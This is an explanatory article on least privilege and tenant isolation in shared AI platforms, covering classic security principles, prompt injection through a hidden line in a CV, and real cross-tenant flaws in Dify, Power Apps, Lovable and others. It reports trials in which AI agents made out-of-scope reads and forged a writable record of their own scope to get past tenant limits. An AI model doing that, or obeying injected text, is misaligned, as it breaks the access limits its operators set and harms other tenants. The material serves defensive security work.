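# Privilege separation and least privilege in multi-tenant AI platforms

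## What do least privilege and privilege separation mean on a shared AI platform?

A multi-tenant AI platform is an online service whose customers share the same software, machines and models. Each customer, usually an organisation, is called a *tenant*. The company that runs the platform, the operator, promises to keep each tenant's users and data separate from everyone else's. Least privilege is the rule that every program and user gets only the permissions its job requires. Privilege separation means dividing a system into parts with different permissions, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not gain the permissions of the rest. Both ideas are decades older than AI assistants, and they are harder to apply when an assistant reads documents and acts in other services.

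### One request, from sign-in to calendar

A shared AI platform might have two paying tenants, a furniture maker and a law firm. The furniture maker employs a recruiter and an administrator who decides which colleagues may open what. The administrator has also allowed a guest, an agent from an outside recruitment firm, to read and edit one folder of job descriptions. A separate trial user has an unpaid account, and the operator's engineers can access the machines that serve all of them. Each of these parties is a *principal*, meaning a person, organisation, program or agent whose authority a system can identify and limit.

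The recruiter signs in and types a request: score the new applications against the job description, and put interviews with the best three in my calendar. Signing in is *authentication*, which establishes who is asking. The platform issues a signed token that carries the recruiter's identity and tenant. *Authorization* determines what the recruiter may do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish the two because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

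The application, which is the operator's own software, runs under a second identity called a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. On this platform, that account can read every tenant's records because the application serves every tenant. From here on, the recruiter's identity is information attached to the request, and it limits what the request can do only where code checks it.

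Retrieval is one such place. When the application searches for applicants' CVs, it should use the recruiter's permissions, even though its own would fetch far more. Microsoft describes this arrangement for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that many tenants share, which can access only what the signed-in user may see rather than the whole tenant's data. This protects data only if the permissions are set correctly, and Microsoft's privacy documentation tells customers to make sure they are, including any permissions given to people outside the organisation.

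The application then joins its own instructions, the recruiter's request and the CVs into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model takes in text and produces text, with no identity that a permission check could use. Part of the output is a *tool call*, a request for other software to read, write, send or run something, in this case to create three calendar entries. If the application carries out the call, it uses either the recruiter's authority or its own (a separate section covers models of agent identity). In both cases, Surapani and colleagues argue, the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and the system around it still has to decide whether to allow it.

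The calendar belongs to another company, and a connector links the two services. A 2026 Microsoft white paper on such links describes the common pattern, in which the connector presents a token that represents both the signed-in user and the app, and the connected service checks at that moment what the user may access. Some connectors instead copy documents into an outside index ahead of time, so the permissions that apply are those from the last copy. A recruiter who lost access to a file on Monday may still get a summary of it on Tuesday. Microsoft wrote the paper to recommend its own assistant over its rivals', but its May 2026 tests also found that none of the three rival assistants could open a file the user couldn't access.

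### The principles of 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offers eight design principles drawn from experience, because nobody then had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws.

One of them, least privilege, means that each program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that completes the job. A privilege is permission to perform a given operation on a given object, such as reading one folder. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps auditors, who have fewer programs to examine after a misuse because fewer could have been responsible. On the example platform, the application's service account violates least privilege because it can read the law firm's files while working for the furniture maker's recruiter, whose request doesn't require them.

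Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) counts the places where a check can go missing on a platform where each tool must filter each database table by tenant. Forty tools and thirty tables make 1,200 such places, and a missing filter returns another customer's rows without raising an error. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a change in somebody's authority must then reach every remembered result. The connector that answers from an old copy can miss such a change.

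Under fail-safe defaults, a principle they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, nobody gets access unless a rule grants it. This makes an administrator's mistakes easier to notice. If the administrator forgets to grant access, the colleague who needs it soon complains. If the administrator instead works from a list of people to keep out and forgets a name, everything appears to work, and the gap can stay open for years.

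Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant because its job is not known in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it everything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. A phone app's developer can list its permissions once, before anyone installs it, but a person or program has to work out the agent's permissions from the user's request, possibly after the agent has already read text from strangers.

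Complete mediation is also harder to achieve. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to control their effects, so designers have to find another level at which to check the agent's actions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege for agents by the current task and context, so permissions change as the task does. An agent needs explicit authorisation for any wider access and should not simply inherit it from the permissions granted at deployment. The document assigns developers to tie permissions to the task, deployers to decide where an agent must stop for fresh approval, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

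### Two keys, or two processes

Another of the eight principles, *separation of privilege*, is easily confused with *privilege separation*. Saltzer and Schroeder described separation of privilege as a lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people or programs hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. The furniture maker would apply this principle by requiring two administrators to approve an export of all its personnel files. *Privilege separation* means splitting a program into parts and giving the dangerous permissions to as few of them as possible. For example, a platform might open uploaded CVs in a process that has no access to email.

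The standard example of privilege separation is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server used to handle each connection in a process that kept full control of the machine throughout, partly because it might need to prove the server's identity again or open a new terminal at any time. A programming error anywhere in that process could let someone take over the machine without logging in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused identity and can reach only an empty directory in the file system. A small privileged process, the monitor, performs the few operations that need privileges, and only on request.

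Much of the protection comes from the design of those requests. Proving the server's identity requires signing a value with a secret key. The unprivileged process never receives the key; it sends the value to the monitor, which returns a signature. The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, each once. After the key exchange it accepts only a request to check whether a user name is valid, and only then an attempt to authenticate. If a request arrives out of turn, the monitor shuts down. Once the user has logged in, a new unprivileged process runs with only that user's permissions.

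The separation required changing about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it did not measurably slow logins. About two thirds of the code, including libraries, now ran without special privilege. From this, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future errors would give an attacker no extra power, a rough figure that assumes errors are spread evenly through the code. Their better evidence comes from five actual flaws, some of them unknown when they built the separation. In each case, it would have kept the attacker from taking control of the machine. One of the flaws was in an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory.

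An attacker inside the unprivileged process can still open local network connections, exhaust the machine's resources, or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of triggering an error. The monitor can check that a request is of a permitted kind and arrives at a permitted moment. This suits a login, where the correct order of events is fixed, but it would be much less useful against a valid request made for the wrong person.

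### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy (1988) described this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, through what he called a nearly true story. It happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing information.

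The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but no check failed because the compiler did the writing and had permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the permission that came with its directory. The compiler had no way to state which one it was using for a given write. Banning output to that directory would have blocked people with a right to write there, and banning the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files. The staff then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

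Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and couldn't do the same for the billing file without having a capability for it. *Confused deputy* has since become the term for a program that can be led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. The application on the example platform could be one, because its service account can read everything.

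### Three boundaries

The platform has to enforce three boundaries. The first separates tenants, so the furniture maker can't access the law firm's files and the trial user can't access either firm's. The second separates roles within a tenant, so the guest can't access the salary records and the recruiter can't access the administrator's settings. The third separates a user from the assistant acting for that user. Suppose the recruiter, who may send any CV to anyone, asks only for three calendar entries. An assistant that mails the CVs to a stranger has violated the third boundary, even though the recruiter had every permission it used.

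A platform can enforce one of these boundaries and fail to enforce another. If a guest reads the salary records, a test of tenant isolation will still pass, because no data left the furniture maker. The formal security goal that Baig and colleagues set for their system has the same gap. It requires that an agent never obtain data from a tenant outside the user's entitlement, but an accountant entitled to both firms' data could ask about one firm and get data from the other without violating this goal. They also treat roles separately. The boundary between user and assistant is the hardest to write down as a rule, because it depends on what the user wanted, which ordinary permission systems don't record.

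### Why one stream of text strains all three

*Prompt injection* means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C (2025) describes an attack on a recruiter's AI assistant in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The line may decide the CV's score, even though the applicant has no account on the system or direct access to it.

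Databases can have a corresponding fault, in which text from a web form runs as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that text from trusted and untrusted sources enters the model [as one sequence of tokens](#), the word fragments it processes, and passes through the same layers.

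Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label, so labels do not restore the line between instructions and data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair this confusion in a model, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

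A designer also cannot simply forbid the model to act on what it reads, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a useful agent may rightly widen a summary to include a second issue if the first depends on it. Whether such a change is welcome depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far the change goes.

The boundary between user and assistant is the easiest to break. If the hidden line contains an instruction to send an email instead of a request for a better score, and the model follows it, the application receives a well-formed tool call from the session of a recruiter who is allowed to send email. The boundary between roles can fail in much the same way. The guest is allowed to edit the folder of job descriptions, and when the administrator's assistant reads that folder, the guest's text reaches a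 model whose tool calls carry an administrator's permissions.

The authority behind a tool call determines whether injected text can cross between tenants. If the token is limited to the furniture maker and the platform checks every access, the text cannot reach the law firm. The danger arises when the model fills in the tenant's name and the credential covers several tenants. Baig and colleagues tested such a tool as part of 373 trials with eight model configurations. Of the 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext, 26 led to an out-of-scope read. The tool served all 26 because it checked only whether the credential covered the tenant. When they removed the tenant from the tool's parameters, the model could no longer name one in a call. In 12 of 56 trials, though, agents bypassed the tool and forged the record of their own scope, which the set-up had left writable. Removing the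 parameter therefore protects the tenant boundary only if the scope is in a signed credential that the agent cannot alter.

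## How does a free or trial account reach another customer's data?

The trial user on the example platform has a real account and a valid token, so a request for one of the law firm's files passes the sign-in check. A later check has to reject the request. In the cases below, that check was missing or wrong.

### What a subscription tier governs

A subscription tier is a commercial arrangement that usually sets an account's features, its message or storage limits, and how the operator may use its data. On the example platform, the terms might let the operator train models on the trial user's conversations but not on the law firm's.

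None of this determines who may open a given file. A quota limits the number of requests, regardless of whose data they return. A paid plan can include document search, but the search still needs code that confines it to the searcher's own tenant. The promise about training binds the operator but doesn't stop a stranger who finds a gap in the software. Even if the law firm had the most expensive contract on the platform, the trial user could still obtain one of its files. Both send their requests to the same *endpoint*, the address at which the software accepts one kind of request, and the file is safe only if that endpoint checks who owns the file.

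A tier can limit which privacy settings a customer may choose. Lovable lets users build software by describing it to an AI model. In its early days, every project on the free tier was public by default, and users had to buy a plan to make one private, according to the company's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). The plan only determined which setting applied, and other code had to enforce it.

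### A trial licence from another tenant

Some products do use the account tier as a barrier. Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed how one such barrier failed in Power Apps, a Microsoft tool that office workers use to build small business applications. He presented the attack in *All You Need Is Guest*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, and wrote it up in 2024 on his blog, mbgsec.

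The attack began with a guest account. Companies invite suppliers as guests to share files with them, and the default settings let any employee invite one by adding the supplier to a new team in Microsoft Teams. A guest should have access only to what somebody has explicitly shared. But employees who build in Power Apps also create *connections*, which are stored credentials for a database or another service, and some employees had shared theirs with everyone in the tenant, including guests.

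A guest without a Power Apps licence still couldn't see the connections, so Bargury started a trial licence in his own tenant. This was enough because Power Apps only checked that the user had a licence in at least one tenant they belonged to, not necessarily the one whose connections they were opening.

Two obstacles remained. Administrators could block whole categories of connection, but Bargury had a way around that block, which he was still disclosing to Microsoft at the time of the talk. The credentials also stayed inside an intermediary service that used them on the user's behalf, and users couldn't directly request a token for that service. Bargury obtained one through another Microsoft program. He could then run commands on the databases behind the connections and copy every table.

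A stricter licence check would have stopped this guest, but any licensed employee could still have copied the databases, because the connections were open to the whole company. Bargury said that licensing is not a security mechanism, although some products use it as one. He advised finding and deleting overshared connections, preferably on a schedule. The attack applies to Power Apps as it was in 2023, when he reported joint work with Microsoft on fixes and "currently no vulns" in his slides.

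### Four flaws in Dify

In Power Apps, the victim's own employees had shared too much, but an attacker could reach Dify customers' data without any such mistake. Dify is open-source software for building chatbots and other AI applications. An organisation can run it on its own machines or use Dify's cloud, where many tenants share one system and anyone can sign up for free. In *DifyTap*, Shani and Zaban (2026) describe four flaws they found for the security company Zafran, three of which worked across tenants in the cloud.

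Dify has two kinds of user. A console user builds and manages applications, and a client only chats with a finished one.

| Flaw | Account needed | What else the attacker needed | What it exposed | Did it cross tenants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace settings without a tenant check | Console account, free in the cloud | The application's identifier | Every later message and response in that application | Yes |
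| Internal service reached through a manipulated path | None, for one of the two routes | The victim's tenant identifier, to affect that tenant | Mostly performance data | Yes |
| Document preview by identifier alone | Console account, free in the cloud | The file's identifier | The first 3,000 characters of a document | Yes |
| Reattached files | Client access to one of the tenant's applications | The file's identifier and a chatbot that reads files | The whole file | No |

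In Dify, a trace records what an application did, including users' messages and the model's responses. Developers can send traces to an outside monitoring service by giving Dify their login details for it. The endpoints that accept these details did not check whether the application belonged to the sender's tenant, so an attacker could enter details for their own monitoring account and receive a copy of every later conversation in somebody else's application. The application's identifier was easy to get because Dify sends it to anyone who opens the application as a client.

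The attacker changes a setting, and Dify's own software then delivers the data. Because the attacker never opens a stored conversation, tenant checks on reading alone would not have stopped the attack. Shani and Zaban's summary describes the attack as possible "without authentication", but in their technical account the attacker must be a console user. According to *CVE-2026-41947 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the attacker needs an account with an editor's role.

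Dify runs plugins, which connect applications to models and tools, in a separate service called the plugin daemon. Other parts of Dify send requests to the daemon, and each request includes the tenant's identifier in its address. The daemon relies on Dify's main application to fill in and validate that identifier.

When a browser requested a plugin's icon, it supplied a file name, which the main application copied unchecked into the address of its request to the daemon. A name containing the sequence for "go up one folder" could redirect that request to a different internal endpoint. Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, the daemon processed whatever the main application forwarded.

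The icon endpoint also didn't require anyone to sign in, according to Shani and Zaban, although NVD's *CVE-2026-41948 Detail* describes an attack by authenticated users. The endpoint accepted a tenant identifier from the caller, so a stranger could fetch another tenant's icons without manipulating the file name. A second endpoint, for cancelling a plugin's installation, had a similar fault. It didn't return the daemon's response to the attacker, but the daemon still carried out the request.

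The flaw's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 is high for what an attacker could get. The attacker couldn't reach most of the daemon's endpoints, because they had little control over the rest of the request. Shani and Zaban still call the design fundamentally flawed, since any endpoint that Dify later adds to the daemon could make the same gap serious.

**Previews and reattached files.** Dify normally gives a signed link to an uploaded file only to users who may open the conversation the file belongs to. The link expires after five minutes by default. Shani and Zaban found two ways to bypass the link.

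The first was the preview that Dify shows while a user adds documents to an application's knowledge base. It took a file's identifier, checked that the file was a document, and returned the beginning of its text, regardless of which tenant had uploaded it. Until December 2025, the preview also opened PDFs with a library that had a publicly known flaw, so someone could have used a malicious PDF to attack the shared machine.

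The second way was to attach the identifier of another person's file to one's own chat message. Dify checked that the file came from the same tenant, but not whether it already belonged to someone else's message. The attacker could then ask the chatbot to repeat the file's contents, which made the chatbot a confused deputy. If the furniture maker ran a public help chatbot and an internal one for personnel questions, a visitor to the public chatbot who had the identifier of a file from the internal one could have read that file.

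Other checks were missing too. Dify's *What's New in v1.14.0?* lists new tenant or ownership checks for knowledge bases, data sources and user lookups. Dify's developers were evidently finding such gaps one at a time.

### Which version was safe?

Organisations running Dify on their own machines had to install the fixes themselves, and public sources disagreed about which version contained them. Shani and Zaban call version 1.14.2, released on 19 May 2026, a partial fix, and version 1.15.0, released on 25 June, the full one. The National Vulnerability Database lists versions up to 1.14.1 as affected by the path flaw, which implies that 1.14.2 is safe. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* also gave 1.14.2 as the patched version.

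The disagreement concerns only the path flaw. VulnCheck's *Dify &lt; 1.14.0 Authorization Bypass via File UUID* (2026) lists the file reattachment flaw as fixed in version 1.14.0. OSV's *Dify &lt; 1.14.2 Authorization Bypass via File Preview Endpoint* (2026) lists the preview flaw as fixed in 1.14.2, and the National Vulnerability Database lists the same version for the trace settings flaw. Dify's *What's New in v1.14.2?* confirms both 1.14.2 fixes but lists none for the path flaw.

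Dify's paid enterprise edition had the same problem. Dify acknowledges in *v3.9.5* (2026) that its first release of that version, on 4 June, "did not fully address" the path flaw, and directs customers to a later hotfix. This makes Shani and Zaban's account the more credible one, and an organisation that stopped updating at 1.14.2 may still be vulnerable.

Someone may since have exploited the flaw. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, includes a report from Previdian, a private feed, that marked the flaw as exploited on 1 September 2026 with 70% confidence. The same entry includes a May assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded only a proof of concept.

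### Why "requires an account" is a weak barrier

VulnCheck issued the public records for the three Dify flaws that crossed tenants. In each, it notes that Dify's cloud allows free self-registration, which makes an account "trivially accessible to any attacker". It scored the trace flaw 9.3 out of 10, as if exploiting it required no privileges, even though it describes the attack as needing an editor's account. The flaw involving reattached files, which stays within one tenant and which VulnCheck scored as requiring some privileges, got 6.

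How much an account requirement protects depends on how people get accounts. In a company's internal system, an account usually comes with a job and the company knows who holds it, so limiting access to authenticated users is a meaningful restriction. The same rule restricts very little on an open platform, because anyone with an email address can get an account in minutes and can open another if the operator closes the first.

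Requiring users to sign in still lets the operator connect one person's requests, limit their rate and close an account that tries thousands of identifiers. It does little against an attacker who already has the right identifier and needs only one request. Charging for accounts or checking identity documents would deter some attackers, but a paying or verified customer would still have no right to the law firm's files.

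A user's role can also be a misleading sign of trust. Anyone who signs up to Dify's cloud has an editor's permissions in their own workspace, and the trace endpoints accepted that role for applications in every other workspace too. Power Apps had a similar flaw because it accepted a licence from the guest's home tenant. A role or licence is useful for access control only if the system also checks which tenant the person holds it in.

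### Lovable's public projects

On 20 April 2026 a security researcher who posts as @weezerOSINT reported that a free Lovable account was enough to read other customers' source code, database credentials and conversations with the AI. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* quotes posts in which the researcher pointed out that users describe their business in these conversations and that some paste in error logs and passwords. The source code could also give access to an application's database. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the researcher showed the code contained credentials for the database behind a finished application.

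Lovable changed its explanation several times that day. It first wrote that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that the behaviour was intentional. It then blamed its documentation for leaving the meaning of "public" unclear. Next it said that HackerOne, which receives researchers' reports on its behalf, had closed reports of the problem because it believed the access was intended. Later it conceded that pointing to the documentation had not been enough. On 22 April it called its first response dismissive and accepted responsibility for the closed reports, because HackerOne's staff had relied on outdated material from Lovable.

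According to Lovable's fuller account, public projects originally exposed their code and conversations by design, so that newcomers could learn from each other. Many users thought "public" meant only that people could visit their finished website. Lovable gradually removed this access during 2025, and from November every new project was private by default. In February 2026, its engineers accidentally restored the access while unifying the permission code. From 3 February to 20 April, any signed-in user with the link to a public project could read its code and conversations. Lovable maintains that private projects were never affected.

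HackerOne received the first report on 22 February, 57 days before the repair. Once the problem was public, Lovable fixed it in less than two hours.

The researcher offered a different explanation, that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects and left the old ones open. The evidence came from one free account in one session. The account was denied access to a project from April 2026 but got the full source code of an older project by the same developer. These results fit both explanations, because the new project would have been private by default and the older one could still have been public.

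SC Media's *Lovable AI coding platform faces scrutiny over data exposure* classifies the flaw as *broken object level authorization*, which usually means that an endpoint doesn't check whether a user has a right to the particular object requested. The label fits Dify's preview better. If Lovable is right that private projects stayed closed, its software did check access, but applied a rule for public projects that the company had abandoned a year earlier. An automated test with a second account, run after every change to the permission code, could have caught the outdated rule.

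Lovable responded by making nearly all existing public projects private and asking owners to opt in to sharing. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### One request in two versions

*Object-level authorization* means deciding whether this user may perform this operation on this object. It is a narrower question than whether the user may use the document viewer at all. Suppose the trial user has learned that the law firm has a document numbered 7041 and asks the example platform for it. The first version of the code takes the tenant from the request:

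```
read_document(request):
    user = check_token(request.token)
    if user is none: refuse

    tenant = request.tenant            # the caller wrote this
    return find_document(tenant, request.document_id)
```

The trial user's token is valid, so the first check succeeds. The code limits every search to one tenant, but the caller chooses the tenant. The user has entered the law firm's name in the tenant field, so the code returns the document from the law firm's files.

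The second version takes the tenant from the session and compares it with the document's owner:

```
read_document(request):
    session = check_token(request.token)   # the server set user and tenant
    if session is none: refuse
    if not is_member(session.user, session.tenant): refuse

    document = find_document(request.document_id)
    if document is none: answer "not found"
    if document.tenant != session.tenant: answer "not found"
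    if not may_read(session.user, document): answer "not found"
    return document
```

The server now takes only the document's number from the request. The session belongs to the trial user's tenant and the document belongs to the law firm, so the comparison fails. The server returns "not found" rather than "forbidden", so the trial user doesn't learn that document 7041 exists.

The membership check is needed even when the server has already put the tenant into the session, because the user may have chosen that tenant. mdpsec's *Writable Tenant Attribute on Public Sign-Up Lets Anyone Pivot Into Any Customer's* (2026) describes an unnamed business product, not an AI platform, where the check would have prevented a takeover. The product read the tenant from a signed token, but its sign-up service let new users write the tenant field themselves and then issued a genuine token containing whatever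 they had written. The signature proved only that the token came from the service. An attacker with one free account who knew a customer's tenant identifier could read that customer's staff directory and send invitations from inside its organisation. The attacker could then move to another customer by rewriting the field and signing in again.

The recommended repair is for the server to set the tenant itself, from an invitation or a verified email domain, and for every endpoint to confirm that the user has a membership record in that tenant. The membership check also means that if the furniture maker removes its guest, the guest's next request fails, even if their token is valid for another hour.

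The last check, `may_read`, separates users within a tenant. Dify's handling of attached files compared tenants but had no equivalent of `may_read`, so one user could read another's file. The preview had neither check. The trace settings show that code that changes an object needs the same checks as code that reads it. Checks inside `read_document` can't prevent the path flaw, because an attacker can redirect the request to another endpoint after they have run. To prevent this, the forwarding service has to reject file names that contain path instructions, and the receiving service has to verify the tenant again.

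### Row-level security

The second version protects only the endpoints where somebody has written it. *Row-level security* moves part of the check into the database. A table carries a rule about who may see or change each row, and the database applies the rule to every query on that table. For the example platform, the rule would be:

```
for every query on the table "documents":
    include a row only if row.tenant = current_session.tenant
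```

If a programmer forgets the tenant comparison and asks only for document 7041, the database returns no rows to the trial user, so the law firm's data is not exposed. Somebody is likely to notice the mistake if legitimate users also get empty results. In Baig and colleagues' illustration, thirty rules on thirty tables would replace 1,200 separate filters.

The application must identify the tenant for each database request, because applications commonly reuse a few open connections for many users. Otherwise, one customer's query may run under the previous customer's name. Some accounts also bypass the database's access rules. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these include administrators and, by default, the owner of a table. If the example platform's service account owned the tables, the rules would not restrict the application, where they are most needed.

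A tenant rule doesn't separate roles within a tenant without a further condition on the user's role. The database also doesn't protect data stored outside it, such as uploaded files in separate storage or text in a search index.

Some applications depend almost entirely on row-level security. Supabase, the database service that Lovable projects use most often, lets a web page query the database directly with a key that every visitor's browser receives. There may be no application code in between to check the query, so a table without a suitable rule can be open to the whole internet. A missing rule exposes the data of people who use a customer's finished application, whereas in the April exposure Lovable's own platform exposed its customers' projects.

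KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, all from web archive pages captured between December 2025 and September 2026. In 24,664 of them, or 71%, the first page sent database records to a visitor who hadn't signed in. Not all of these are leaks, because some records, such as a shop's product list, are supposed to be public. The 7,403 projects whose records contained email addresses are more worrying, although some of those addresses may be public too. Examples of the exposed records include more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and over 200,000 chat messages.

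UpGuard, another security company, ran a narrower test on about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, requesting a table called "users" from each. It found 16,326 databases with openly readable tables, 9,104 of which held personal data, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such scans. The two studies chose their websites differently and counted different things, so their percentages can't be compared, but both found thousands of databases where anyone could read personal details.

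There is a dispute over who should have prevented this. According to the public vulnerability record reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), insufficient row-level security in Lovable, up to April 2025, let strangers read and write the tables of generated sites. Lovable contests the record, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Customers do know best which tables should be public, but many of them can't program, by the company's own account, and came to Lovable so that an AI model would write the software for them. It is hard to expect them to notice a missing database rule.

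Abbi Labs reports that Supabase stopped making new tables available to web pages automatically on 30 October 2026. This default is safer, but tables that existed before then keep the access they had.

### Why an unguessable identifier is not a permission

Dify labels files with UUIDs, long identifiers that are meant to be unique. A random UUID has 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ values. If a platform held a billion files and an attacker tried a billion identifiers every second for a year, the chance of finding even one file would be about six in a trillion. Such long odds can tempt developers to treat knowing a file's identifier as proof of permission to open it.

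An attacker rarely has to guess an identifier, though, because software shares them freely. Dify gave an application's identifier to every client who opened the application, and it returned the tenant's identifier to anyone who uploaded a file to it. Shani and Zaban note that a file's identifier can turn up in a browser's history or cache, or leak through another vulnerability. An attacker who could read only Dify's database would find the files' identifiers but not their contents, and could then use the preview to read the first 3,000 characters of each document.

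Some services deliberately let anyone with a link open a document. Such a link works somewhat like one of Hardy's capabilities. This design can be reasonable if the service keeps the link secret, lets the owner cancel it, and shows the owner what the link permits. Dify's signed links came close, since they expired after minutes and were issued only to people who could open the conversation. Shani and Zaban found that a link could be reused until it expired, even though it contained a random value of the kind normally used to prevent reuse. The larger problem was that the preview also accepted the permanent identifier, so the signed link was unnecessary.

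Random identifiers are still worth using. If files are numbered in order, an attacker who finds a missing check can download all of them by counting. With UUIDs, the attacker must first obtain each identifier. But identifiers alone can't reflect a change in somebody's rights. Under the second version of the code, deleting one membership record ends a recruiter's access when they leave the furniture maker. A platform that relied only on identifiers would have to replace the identifier of every file the recruiter had ever opened.

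## How do shared machines, caches and internal services connect tenants?

A check inside `read_document` stops a trial user who sends requests to the operator's software. Many AI platforms also run programs that customers supply, which don't have to call `read_document`. These programs run on the operator's machines, close to other tenants' data, and can try anything those machines allow.

### A model file can be a program

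A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but a model file can also contain commands. Pickle, a common way of saving models in the programming language Python, stores the steps for rebuilding the saved objects. Those steps can include any command, which runs on the machine that opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this danger by storing only the numbers. However, many platforms also accept the code around the model or a complete training job, and these can run commands too.

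Assistants that write code create the same problem. If the furniture maker's recruiter asks for a chart of applications per month, the model writes a short program and the platform runs it. The trial user can ask for a program that tries to open every file and connect to every network address it can reach. The operator therefore has to treat all such code as untrusted and run it in a *sandbox*, an environment with restricted access to files and networks.

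Operators build sandboxes from several kinds of barrier, which differ in what the tenants on either side still share.

| Barrier between tenants | What each tenant gets | What the tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Its own memory | The operating system, and any files that both processes' accounts may open |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and usually the network | The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the machine |
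| Virtual machine | Its own operating system, including the kernel | The physical machine and the software that divides it up |
| Separate hardware | Its own machine | The operator's network, internal services and administration tools |

An attacker who exploits an error in the kernel can get out of a container and into its neighbours. In a virtual machine, the same attacker would also have to exploit an error in the software that divides up the hardware. Stronger barriers cost more. A virtual machine uses extra memory, and a machine reserved for one tenant sits idle whenever that tenant isn't using it, which is expensive if it contains AI chips. ChatGPT's data analysis tool uses containers, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*.

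The other three arrangements usually share the items in the table's last row too. A sandbox has to receive work, return results and often install software. If one internal service handles these tasks for every tenant, it connects the tenants, no matter how strong the barrier around each sandbox is.

### Three platforms in 2024

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz demonstrated this in 2024 by becoming customers of three AI platforms and running their own code there.

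Hugging Face, where people publish and try out AI models, loaded uploaded models on its own servers. Researchers at Wiz uploaded a pickle file that ran commands, which gave them control of a container. From there they reached the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine collects its own credentials, and obtained the identity of the machine hosting the container. That identity gave them a route towards other customers' models. In a separate Hugging Face product for hosting small applications, they could also write to a store of container images that all customers shared, so they could have replaced another customer's application. Platforms can fix such flaws by blocking containers from the metadata address and limiting each customer's credential to that customer's own images. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

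Replicate runs models that customers package as containers. A container run by researchers at Wiz shared its network connections with one of Replicate's own containers, which had an unencrypted connection to a queue of requests from many customers. Replicate's software had already signed in to the queue, so the researchers could insert commands into the open connection without a password. This would have let them read or alter other customers' prompts and results. Replicate later encrypted its internal traffic and restricted the network privileges of model containers.

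SAP AI Core, a service for training and running business models, used a network filter to block customers' jobs from reaching internal services. The filter exempted its own traffic, and a customer could start a job under the filter's user ID, so that job could bypass it. Several of the internal services required no login. One of them, an old deployment tool, gave researchers at Wiz administrator control of the whole cluster and access to cloud credentials that customers had stored there. Wiz also bypassed SAP's first fix, and SAP completed the repairs in May 2024.

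The researchers didn't need to exploit a kernel bug on any of the three platforms. Giving each customer a virtual machine would have helped at Replicate, because each model would then have had its own network connections. But it would have done little at SAP, where the internal services accepted commands from anyone who could reach them.

### The package store behind ChatGPT

Alexey Bukhteyev of the security company Check Point found a similar connection in ChatGPT two years later. Check Point Research published his report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, on 8 September 2026.

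ChatGPT runs a user's code in a container that is not supposed to reach the internet or any other account's container. The code may need software packages, so OpenAI kept them in an internal store, built with Artifactory, that containers of different accounts could all reach.

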